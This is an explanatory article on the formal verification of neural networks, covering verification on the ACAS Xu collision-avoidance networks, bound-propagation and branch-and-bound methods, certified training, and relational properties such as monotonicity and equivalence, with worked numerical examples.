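# Formal verification of neural networks: what is proved for one network and which limits hold for all

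## What it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification of neural networks means trying to prove statements about a trained network mathematically. Someone specifies how the network should behave over a range of inputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the network behaves that way for every input in the range, or to find an input for which it does not. The aim comes from older work on conventional software and hardware. The turning point for neural networks came in 2017, when a group at Stanford University proved safety properties of networks meant to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has measured the performance of current verifiers since 2020.

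### The question

The usual object of study is a feed-forward network, which takes a list of numbers $x$ and passes it through a series of layers. As Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) set it out in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer $i$ computes

$$z_i = \sigma(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $z_0$ is the input, $W_i$ is a matrix of weights, $b_i$ is a list of constants (the biases) and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, the activation. The standard choice in this field is the ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases. After that they stay put, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function $f$ that consists of nothing but linear maps and comparisons with zero. Its graph is a patchwork of flat pieces that meet at creases.

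To pose a verification question, choose a set $X$ of inputs and a condition $P$ on the outputs, and ask whether

$$\text{for every } x \in X, \quad P(f(x)) \text{ holds.}$$

$X$ and $P$ together make up the specification. In practice most verifiers search for the opposite, an $x$ in $X$ for which $P(f(x))$ fails. Such an $x$ is a counterexample, and a verifier that can show there is none has proved the property. (Hence a quirk of the literature: result tables print UNSAT, for "unsatisfiable", when the property holds.)

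A toy network shows how verification differs from testing. It has one input, two hidden neurons that compute $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(-x,0)$, and an output that adds them, so the output is $|x|$. Let $X$ be the interval from −1 to 1, and let the condition be that the output is at least 0.001. The condition fails only for inputs within 0.001 of zero, which make up a thousandth of the interval. A test of a thousand random inputs will miss the failure about 37 percent of the time. With one input, a fine enough grid would catch it. With five inputs, a grid of a hundred points per axis already has ten billion points, and a bad input can still lie between them. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes a test, which checks one input vector, from a proof, which covers the whole admissible set.

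### Three possible answers

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) defines an instance as one network, one specification and one time limit, which is included because verification can take a very long time. The verifier returns "proved", "violated" with a counterexample, or "unknown". For most purposes, running out of time counts as "unknown".

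A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every instance given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that returns "unknown" for every instance is sound, though useless. A complete verifier may still fail to settle an instance within a given time limit.

The two definite answers also require different amounts of trust. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, so whoever accepts it has to trust the verifier or have a simpler program check a record of the verifier's reasoning. Because false verdicts matter so much, the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, while a correct answer of either kind earns 10 and "unknown" earns nothing.

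An "unknown" result usually reflects a limit of the verifier rather than a problem with the network. Many verifiers save time by replacing the network with a relaxation, a simpler description that includes everything the network can do and some things it can't. For example, the toy network's output never exceeds 1.5, since $|x|$ is at most 1 on the interval. But if the verifier bounds each hidden neuron separately, each one can reach 1, so the upper bound on their sum is 2 and the verifier can't prove the property. The separate bounds leave out the fact that the two neurons are never positive at the same time. Liu and colleagues describe the general case, in which the computed set of outputs can extend outside the permitted set even though the true set lies within it.

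An "unknown" result is not evidence that a network is safe or unsafe, because the share of unsettled instances that are violations depends on where the instances came from. Results from the 2026 competition show this. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal verifier that searches quickly for counterexamples and then tries a fast relaxation. It settled 92 of 186 instances about aircraft networks. Three stronger tools settled all 186, and their results show that the property held in 85 of the 94 instances SuperSimple left open and failed in nine. That is a lower failure rate than in the whole set, presumably because the quick search had already found the easy counterexamples. On another set of 60 instances, for which the designers had planted counterexamples that are hard to find, SuperSimple left 49 open, and at least 45 of those were violations.

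### The aircraft networks

Those 186 instances concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose networks have been a standard test for verifiers since 2017. The system tracks a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). Its designers had worked out the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the advisories' scores in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that even after heavy thinning, the table covered 120 million situations and took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics hardware. Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the table, which cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000.

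The version used in verification consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers of 50, and it outputs a score for each of the five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

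Engineers had previously tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no such number could rule out faulty behaviour in a continuous function, and wrote down ten properties to prove instead. Property 3 is typical. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. Both are moving at 960 feet per second or more. For every input in that box, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. In other words, the network must never tell an aircraft to carry on as it is when another is coming straight at it. (At those speeds the two are less than a second from meeting, so this is a very modest demand.)

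The verifier Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks on which it was tested, in just under eight hours of total running time. It extends the simplex method, which solves systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs directly. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex also outperformed general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about the aircraft networks, with four hours allowed for each. It answered all eight, while the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three and the solvers CVC4 and Z3 answered none.

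The group tested Reluplex on 171 instances of the ten properties. It proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five. The 2026 competition included those five among its 186 instances, and three verifiers settled every one within a limit of 116 seconds. CAV, the Computer Aided Verification conference, gave Reluplex's five authors its 2024 award for applying computer-aided verification to real-world networks. They had proved their procedure sound and complete on paper, but they did not claim that the program was sound, because it rounds its arithmetic.

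Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 were violations of property 2, under which "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues decided that this behaviour was acceptable and the specification too strict, since the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The other counterexample, to property 8, exposed a real disagreement with the table, which they meant to correct by retraining.

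Proved properties have the opposite weakness, because they cover only what somebody thought to write down. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, situation by situation. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 percent of cases where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of cases where it calls for a turn. Some of this gap may come from the tables, which are evidently not the ones Julian and colleagues describe. They hold about 90 million situations for each previous advisory, while those of Julian and colleagues hold 120 million for all five advisories together. Not every disagreement is a mistake, either. In simulations by Julian and colleagues, a network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. Still, a reader could hardly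 have predicted this much disagreement from the list of proved properties alone.

### Properties of the function itself

The ten properties make sense only for aircraft. Others apply to almost any network, because they concern the shape of the function it computes and not the meaning of its inputs. These are structural properties, and the main ones are:

- Local robustness: every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given input $x_0$ receives the same label as $x_0$.
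- Monotonicity: raising a chosen input never lowers the output.
- Bounded rate of change: for some fixed number $L$, the outputs for $x$ and $x'$ never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.
- Equivalence: two networks give the same output, or nearly the same, for every input in $X$.
- Injectivity: different inputs always give different outputs.

Local robustness is the property researchers have studied most. It is also the narrowest, because each proof covers only the area around a single input. Katz and colleagues tested it at five arbitrary points of one aircraft network. They found that the network's advisory changed within a distance of 0.05 of one point, but proved that it stayed the same even within 0.1 of another. Although the network was the same, the first result would have been a poor guide to the second.

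### How far a limit reaches

The same caution applies when a verifier fails. A verifier that runs out of time on one instance will also fail on another if the cause of the first failure is present there too. The five instances on which Reluplex failed in 2017 still had the same networks and properties in 2026, but newer verifiers did not fail on them.

A cause can sit at any of five levels, and the level determines which other instances share the limit.

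| Where the limit sits | Which instances share it | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The problem itself | A whole class of questions, for every verifier | Only a change to an easier question |
| A method | Every instance given to verifiers that work in this way | A different method |
| An architecture | All networks of this design, whatever their weights | A different design |
| One trained network | Every question about these particular weights | Retraining, or rewriting the weights |
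| One query | This region, this condition and this time limit | A smaller region, a weaker condition or more time |

One can find the level by changing one ingredient and holding the others fixed, either by giving the same instance to a verifier that works differently or by asking the same question about a second network with the same design but different weights. The program ReluSplitter, which Ladner and colleagues include among the competition's sources of instances, takes a network and builds another that computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. It makes more of the ReLUs receive inputs of either sign within the region, so a verifier can no longer treat them as simple linear steps. The fourth row of the table refers to weights rather than behaviour because two networks that behave identically can still differ in how hard they are to verify.

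Limits of the problem itself must be established by mathematical proof, usually about the worst case, because no number of failed attempts can show that every possible verifier would fail. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies monotonicity, equivalence and several security questions by their worst-case difficulty, and notes that problems in one of the hardest classes "may still have easy instances". Such results hold even for verifiers that nobody has written yet, but they do not predict how long any particular instance will take.

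## How a single instance is decided

Most current verifiers start with a quick search for a counterexample. If that finds nothing, they compute a bound on the output that holds for every allowed input, and tighten it as far as they can. If the bound is still too loose, they split the instance into cases and bound each case separately. They keep splitting until they have proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

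A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is large enough to show all of this. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad h_1 = \max(z_1, 0), \quad h_2 = \max(z_2, 0), \quad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The property to prove is $y \le 2.5$. It holds because $y$ simplifies to $x_1 + \max(|x_1|, |x_2|)$, which is never more than 2. Trained networks rarely simplify like that, so a verifier needs a general method for deriving an upper bound of 2.5 or less from the weights.

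### Searching for a counterexample

The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). The program picks a starting point, computes the direction in which $y$ rises fastest, takes a small step that way, moves back into the permitted region if the step leaves it, and repeats. If it starts at (0.2, 0.1), both neurons are active (their inputs are positive) and $y = 2x_1$, so the search climbs to $x_1 = 1$, where $y = 2$, and stops. If it starts at (−0.5, −0.2), it never moves, because both neurons are inactive and $y$ is zero at every nearby point.

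For this reason, verifiers restart the search from many points. One set of competition instances that Ladner and colleagues describe contains only instances on which an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found no counterexample. Most violations take much less effort to find. SuperSimple, which finds counterexamples only through this kind of search, found 1,007 in the main track of the 2026 competition, while the winner found 1,182.

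In the example the search tops out at 2, which is not yet a proof.

### Bounding the output

Interval arithmetic gives the bound that takes the least computation. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 2, and $y$ is at most 4. In a deeper network the verifier repeats this layer by layer. If each input $i$ to a layer lies within $r_i$ of $c_i$, then the layer's outputs before the ReLU lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc + b$, coordinate by coordinate, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the bound is loose because it allows $h_1$ and $h_2$ to reach 2 together, although $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$ and $h_2$ only when $x_2 = -1$.

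To keep track of the shared inputs, a verifier can enclose each ReLU between straight lines. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU does nothing and $h = z$. If $u \le 0$, then $h = 0$. Either way the neuron is linear and the verifier loses nothing. The trouble comes from unstable neurons, those with $l < 0 < u$. On that range the graph of the ReLU runs flat from $(l, 0)$ to the origin and then rises to $(u, u)$. It bends upwards, so it lies below the straight line that joins its two ends. That line has slope $u/(u-l)$, which gives

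$$h \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l), \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z.$$

The three lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Its height at $z = 0$ is $-lu/(u-l)$ and its area is $-lu/2$, so the error is largest for neurons whose range extends far on both sides of zero.

In the example $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so $h \le z/2 + 1$ for both neurons. Adding the two bounds gives

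$$y \le \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2} + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which is exactly what intervals could not do. (The same step deals with the network for $|x|$ in the previous section. There the intervals gave 2, and the lines give the exact maximum, 1.)

CROWN, a method from 2018, does this for deep networks by working backwards from the output. It starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight by a lower line $\alpha z$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Then it writes each $z$ in terms of the layer before and repeats the replacement until it reaches the input, where it has a single linear bound $y \le a \cdot x + c$. The verifier maximizes this bound over a box by setting each input to the top of its range if its coefficient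 is positive and to the bottom if it is negative. The lines at every layer depend on $l$ and $u$, so the verifier must first run the same procedure for each hidden neuron, treating it as the output. All of this is matrix multiplication, which runs well on graphics processors (GPUs). *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that CROWN can be orders of magnitude faster than solving the triangle constraints with a linear-programming solver.

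The linear bound still reaches 3, which is more than 2.5. It does so at (1, 0), for example, where the relaxation allows $h_1 = h_2 = 1.5$. The verifier can run the network on that input and get $y = 2$, so the input is not a counterexample and the instance is still undecided.

### Tightening the bound

CROWN leaves the slope $\alpha$ of each lower line open, and a good choice can settle an instance. The output $h_1 + h_2$ uses only upper lines, so to see the effect, change the output to $h_2 - h_1$ and ask for a proof that it never exceeds 2.5. (Its true maximum is 2.) Since $h_1$ now has a negative weight, its lower line comes into play:

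$$h_2 - h_1 \le \frac{z_2}{2} + 1 - \alpha z_1.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the right-hand side reaches 3 at $x_1 = x_2 = -1$, and the proof fails. With any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1/2, it never exceeds 2. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier remains sound no matter when the search stops. The search needs repeated backward passes, while CROWN needs only one.

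For the original output no choice of slope helps, and neither does a linear-programming solver. As long as the relaxation treats the two neurons separately, (1, 0) with $h_1 = h_2 = 1.5$ remains allowed. A cutting plane removes such points with an inequality that links several neurons. Here one that works is

$$h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 1.$$

The cut holds whichever neurons are active, because the left-hand side is $2x_1$, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ or 0, and none of these can exceed $x_1 + 1$. It rules out the false alarm and lowers the bound to 2, which proves the property. Finding cuts is the hard part, because this check went through all four combinations of active and inactive neurons, and verifiers add cuts to avoid doing that. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, has two cutting-plane methods but still relies mainly on splitting.

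### Splitting into cases

When the relaxation cannot settle an instance, branch and bound divides it in two. The standard method is to choose an unstable neuron and consider the inputs that make it active separately from those that make it inactive. The neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation.

Splitting the example on $h_1$ settles the inactive case. The active case still has a bound of 3 because $h_2$ keeps its triangle relaxation, so it needs another split.

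| Case | Upper bound on $y$ | Largest value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | $x_1 + 2$ | 3 | split on $h_1$ |
| $h_1$ inactive | $(x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$ | 2 | proved |
| $h_1$ active | $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1$ | 3 | split on $h_2$ |
| $h_1$ active, $h_2$ inactive | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | proved |
| $h_1$ active, $h_2$ active | $2x_1$ | 2 | proved |

The three proved cases cover every input, so $y \le 2.5$ holds throughout the region. If the property had been $y \le 1.9$, the search would have found a counterexample. In the last case the bound reaches 2 at $x_1 = 1$, and running the network there confirms an output of 2.

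Each combination of states for the unstable neurons gives a case in which the network is linear and a verifier can find an exact answer. There are finitely many cases, so a verifier that solves each one correctly is complete.

The last step of CROWN maximises over the whole input box and ignores the split. For the output $h_2 - h_1$ in the case $z_1 \ge 0$, we have $h_1 = z_1$, and the bound becomes $z_2/2 + 1 - z_1$. It reaches 3 at $x_1 = x_2 = -1$, but this point is outside the case because $z_1 = -2$ there. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds a term $\beta z_1$ with $\beta \ge 0$. This term is never negative within the case, so the upper bound stays valid, and outside the case it lowers the bound when $\beta > 0$. With $\beta = 1$ the bound becomes $z_2/2 + 1$, which is at most 2.

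Wang and colleagues proved that the best choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives the same bound as a linear-programming solver that includes the split constraints, provided the ranges $l$ and $u$ stay fixed. The multipliers also reveal empty cases, in which no input produces the required combination of active and inactive neurons. With a limit of one hour per property, their verifier took an average of 118 seconds on 100 robustness properties of a network trained on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) and timed out on 3 percent. An older branch-and-bound verifier built on linear programming averaged 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36 percent.

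A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the range of $x_1$ at 0 and at 0.5 produces three boxes, on which CROWN bounds $y$ by 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which is also a proof. This works well when there are few inputs, as in the aircraft networks, which have five. An image has thousands, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the resulting rapid growth in the number of boxes as the reason to split neurons instead. PyRAT, another competition entrant, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

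In fact, the example needs no split. The initial bound was $y \le x_1 + 2$, so every input with $x_1 \le 0.5$ was already safe. On the remaining box, $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie between −0.5 and 2, the triangles are smaller, and the new bound is $0.8(2x_1 + 1) \le 2.4$. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) builds a general method on this idea. It uses each linear constraint found during the search to shrink the input box, then quickly updates the ranges of the hidden neurons. Most verifiers compute those ranges only once, at the start, because fully recomputing them for every case takes too long. On one network with up to 1,600 unstable neurons, full recomputation could take 10 seconds per case, while the faster update took 0.3 seconds. Zhou and colleagues report up to 96 percent fewer cases on some instances.

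The choice of which neuron to split also matters. Wang and colleagues tried two selection rules on the same network. One uses a formula to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. The other tries out the splits that the formula ranks highest and keeps the best one, which cut the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000. The order in which a verifier visits the cases makes little difference to a proof, which has to cover all of them, but it can greatly speed up a refutation. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) first check the cases that look most likely to contain a counterexample, and report speedups of up to 80 times on CIFAR-10.

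A verifier can skip bounding some cases. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, found that the bound almost never gets worse when a case is split. Their verifier therefore fixes several neurons at once and backtracks if it has split further than necessary, which reduces the average time by 17 to 30 percent.

### Other methods

Linear bounds with branch and bound won the 2026 competition, but verifiers can also describe what a network can do in other ways. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) presents the choice as a trade-off between precision and computation, and each method below balances the two differently.

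**Mixed-integer programming.** This method gives each unstable neuron a variable $a$ that is 0 when the neuron is inactive and 1 when it is active, and adds the constraints

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le ua, \quad h \le z - l(1 - a).$$

With $a = 1$ these constraints force $h = z$, and with $a = 0$ they force $h = 0$, so the encoding is exact. A general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi can then solve the whole instance, using search and cutting-plane methods developed over decades. If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle, so in the example the optimiser starts from the same bound of 3. The method is slow, and a mixed-integer verifier ran out of time on 68 percent of the CIFAR-10 properties above. α,β-CROWN uses it for smaller networks.

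**Zonotopes.** A zonotope is a box that a linear map has stretched and tilted. Verifiers store it as a centre plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Linear layers map zonotopes to zonotopes exactly, so the shared inputs stay linked. At an unstable ReLU the verifier adds one new direction to cover the error. In the example this gives

$$y = x_1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2,$$

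where $e_1$ and $e_2$ lie between −1 and 1. So $y$ lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound matches CROWN's, but the lower one is worse than the true minimum, 0, which CROWN gets with $\alpha = 0$. In return a single forward pass bounds every neuron at once. CORA and PyRAT both use zonotopes.

**Star sets.** A star set allows linear constraints on those numbers as well. This lets the verifier cut the star exactly in two at an unstable neuron, and the final pieces together make up the exact set of possible outputs. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can use star sets to construct the complete set of counterexamples, while most tools return only one. But each bound may require solving a linear program, and the number of stars can double at every unstable neuron, so NNV tries approximate sets first.

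**Conflict-driven search.** NeuralSAT uses a technique from solvers for logic problems. Whenever it closes a case, it finds which neuron states were responsible and records a rule against that combination. Suppose it has just closed the case with $h_1$ active and $h_2$ inactive. With $h_2$ inactive, $y = h_1 \le 2$ whether or not $h_1$ is active, so the rule can leave out $h_1$ and say only that any counterexample must have $h_2$ active. In a larger network, such a rule can close cases that the verifier has not reached yet. Deriving and storing the rules takes extra work, and a rule that names many neurons seldom applies again.

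**Semidefinite relaxations.** An exact description of the ReLU is $h \ge 0$, $h \ge z$ and $h(h - z) = 0$. Lines cannot express the last condition. A semidefinite relaxation can, because it treats each product of two variables as a variable in its own right and requires the matrix of these products to have no negative eigenvalues, as a matrix of genuine products never does. In the example one can find the bound by hand. Write $h_1 = z_1/2 + d_1$ and $h_2 = z_2/2 + d_2$. The quadratic condition then becomes $d_1^2 = z_1^2/4$, and likewise for $d_2$, so

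$$d_1^2 + d_2^2 = \frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2}{2} \le 1.$$

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 1 have a sum of at most $\sqrt{2}$, so $y = x_1 + d_1 + d_2 \le 1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$. This proves the property without a split or a cut.

Semidefinite verification takes a lot of computation because the number of products grows with the square of the number of neurons. Wang and colleagues report that one semidefinite verifier takes two to three hours per property on a GPU. Their own method took seconds and proved more properties on average, because its speed left time for many splits.

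*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter version, the doubly non-negative relaxation. It describes each neuron by $h$ and $h - z$, neither of which can be negative. The product of any two such quantities can't be negative either, so the relaxation also requires every entry of the matrix to be zero or more. For the two neurons in this example, which the paper also uses, the new region is strictly smaller than the ordinary semidefinite one. In tests on 100 random networks with ten hidden neurons, the method matched the exact answer 95 percent of the time.

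To reduce the computation the relaxation requires, Zhang and colleagues replace the large matrix with the product of a thin matrix and its transpose. This leaves far fewer unknowns, but the solver may return a solution that is only locally optimal, which is not a valid bound. They therefore search for a certificate that no better solution exists, but at present that search is as large a problem as solving for the full matrix. A standard solver given the full matrix ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on larger, trained networks is an open question.

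Semidefinite ideas have been more successful as part of bound propagation. They help most when the region is a ball rather than a box, since the corners of a box around an $n$-dimensional ball are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN therefore propagates an ellipsoid through the network alongside the intervals. But a layer's weights usually tilt the ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN replaces it with a larger axis-aligned one. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted ellipsoid. On five image classifiers, this raised verified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and is proved robust on, by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

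### Why unstable neurons drive the cost

Every method above handles stable neurons exactly and with almost no computation. Unstable neurons cause difficulty in two ways. First, the triangle relaxation of each one adds error to the bound, and this error carries into the ranges of later layers, where it can make more neurons unstable. Second, the search may have to split each one. With $U$ unstable neurons there are up to $2^U$ combinations of active and inactive, so ten more can multiply the work by about a thousand.

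Branch and bound exists to avoid that worst case. The example needed three cases out of four. The 208,000 branches that Wang and colleagues counted would cover every case for fewer than 18 neurons. The total size of a network is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Albarghouthi (2021) reports in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that exact methods had by then verified networks with around 100,000 ReLUs, which would have been infeasible if most of them had been unstable.

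The number of unstable neurons depends on the query as well as the weights. A larger input region widens every neuron's range, so more ranges include zero. Chiu and colleagues cite this as one reason branch and bound loses its advantage as the permitted disturbance grows.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Because the weights also matter, developers can train networks to be easier to verify. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues found that networks with many zero weights were much easier to verify, so that previously intractable problems became solvable. Rewarding stable neurons during training then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes a penalty for unstable neurons equal to the distance from zero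 to the nearer end of the neuron's range. Both neurons in the example would have a penalty of 2.

Certified training makes the provable bound part of the training objective. Its simplest form runs interval arithmetic at each training step to find, for every wrong label, a guaranteed lower limit on the correct label's lead. Training then adjusts the weights to raise those limits by narrowing the intervals. Narrower intervals are less likely to include zero, so unstable neurons also become rarer.

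The way a network is trained can greatly affect how easily its robustness can be proved. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares training methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network trained on adversarial examples alone labelled 99.47 percent of the test images correctly and withstood attack on 98.97 percent, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A network trained with interval bounds labelled slightly fewer unaltered images correctly, 98.87 percent, but the verifier proved it robust on 98.26 percent of the test set. The attack results give no reason to think that the adversarially trained network was less robust, but its robustness was much harder to prove.

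Certified training reduces accuracy more on harder data. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained with a recent method that combines interval bounds with adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, with disturbances of up to 8/255 per pixel, the two networks labelled about 57 percent of images correctly, and the verifier proved about 35 percent robust. With disturbances of up to 2/255, the standard network labelled 84 percent correctly, and the verifier proved 66 percent robust. A wider network was almost two points more accurate, but the verifier proved only 60 percent robust.

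Although these networks were built to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. The timeout rate was 14 percent for the wider network at 2/255, but just over 1 percent for both networks at 8/255. The rate was probably lower at the larger radius, even though a larger disturbance should make more neurons unstable, because the networks had to learn much narrower intervals for anything to be provable there, which made them less accurate.

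## How structural properties are turned into instances

The verifiers described so far check properties of one run of one network, but showing that a network violates monotonicity requires comparing its outputs on two inputs, one lower and one higher. Equivalence and a bounded rate of change also involve two runs. Properties that compare runs are called relational, and they include some kinds of fairness. For example, *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that can prove that a prediction stays the same when only a sensitive attribute changes.

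Existing kinds of verifiers can check a property that compares two runs. One builds a larger network that contains both runs and verifies an ordinary property of that network.

### Two runs in one network

A product network consists of two unconnected copies of the network $f$, one receiving $x$ and the other $x'$, followed by a linear layer that subtracts one output from the other. It has twice as many inputs and neurons as $f$. The specification defines how $x$ and $x'$ are related and what condition the difference must satisfy, and a counterexample is a pair of inputs.

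For monotonicity in input $i$, with a single output, the property is

$$\text{for all } x, x' \in X: \quad x_i \le x'_i \text{ and } x_j = x'_j \text{ for } j \ne i \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') - f(x) \ge 0.$$

For equivalence within a tolerance $\delta$, the second copy gives way to another network $g$, and both receive the same input:

$$\text{for all } x \in X \text{ and every output } k: \quad |f_k(x) - g_k(x)| \le \delta.$$

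A bound $L$ on the rate of change requires

$$\text{for all } x, x' \in X: \quad |f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The smallest $L$ for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of $f$ on $X$. The right-hand side looks awkward for a verifier, since the permitted difference depends on how far apart the inputs are. If distance means the largest change in any single input, there is a simple fix. Write $x' = x + d$, add one more input $t$ with $-t \le d_j \le t$ for every $j$, and ask for a proof that $f(x + d) - f(x) \le Lt$. Every constraint is now linear. (The pair in reverse order takes care of the absolute value.)

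If one of the two inputs is fixed, its output is a known number and one copy of the network is enough. Local robustness, which compares nearby inputs with a fixed input $x_0$, is therefore easy to express for an ordinary verifier. Monotonicity also has a local version. Ladner and colleagues describe monotonicity properties for a set of competition networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, and these properties concern shifts of 5 to 20 percent from a given point.

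### Why plain copies lose precision

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) also uses the two-neuron network from the previous section as its running example, but with inputs between 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1. Suppose $x_1$ rises by $d$, which is between 0 and 0.1, and stays within the input range, while $x_2$ stays the same. The first neuron is always active with these inputs, so its output rises by exactly $d$. The second computes $\max(z_2, 0)$ with $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, so its output rises by at most $d$ and never falls. The network's output therefore rises by between 0 and 0.2.

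The crudest approach is to bound the output of each copy of the network separately and subtract. Zonotopes bound each output between 0 and 3, so the difference could be anything from −3 to 3. Even the exact range of 0 to 2 would hardly help, since it still allows a difference of 2. Separate ranges don't account for the two inputs being nearly equal.

A product network keeps that fact, and linear bounds can use it. With the triangle relaxation for both copies of the second neuron, the upper bound is

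$$y' - y \le d + \frac{z_2 + d + 1}{2} - \frac{z_2}{2} = 1.5d + 0.5 \le 0.65.$$

The corresponding lower bound is −0.5, so the verifier can't yet prove that the network is monotone in $x_1$. Even at $d = 0$, when both copies receive the same input and must give the same output, the relaxation allows the outputs to differ by 0.5. This is because at $z_2 = 0$ it allows one copy of the neuron to output 0 and the other 0.5.

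Splitting repairs this, but the product network has about twice as many unstable neurons as the original. If the original has $U$, the number of possible cases goes from $2^U$ to $4^U$.

Differential verification avoids much of that work by propagating the difference between the runs, $\Delta$, through the network directly. When both runs use the same weights, a linear layer turns $\Delta$ into $W\Delta$ and the biases cancel. At a ReLU, $\max(z + \Delta, 0) - \max(z, 0)$ lies between 0 and $\Delta$ because the slope of a ReLU is between 0 and 1. In the example, the first neuron contributes $d$ and the second contributes between 0 and $d$. This gives the exact range, 0 to 0.2, and proves monotonicity without a split.

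The same idea works for two different networks. If the layers have weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and biases $b_1$ and $b_2$, the new difference is

$$W_1 \Delta + (W_1 - W_2)z + (b_1 - b_2),$$

where $z$ is the second network's value before the layer. When one network is a slightly altered version of the other, the last two terms are small. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) applies this to equivalence. It sets $\Delta$ to zero at the input, since both networks receive the same $x$, and computes a zonotope for the difference alongside one for each network. All three have to share the same underlying variables, or the result is no tighter than plain subtraction.

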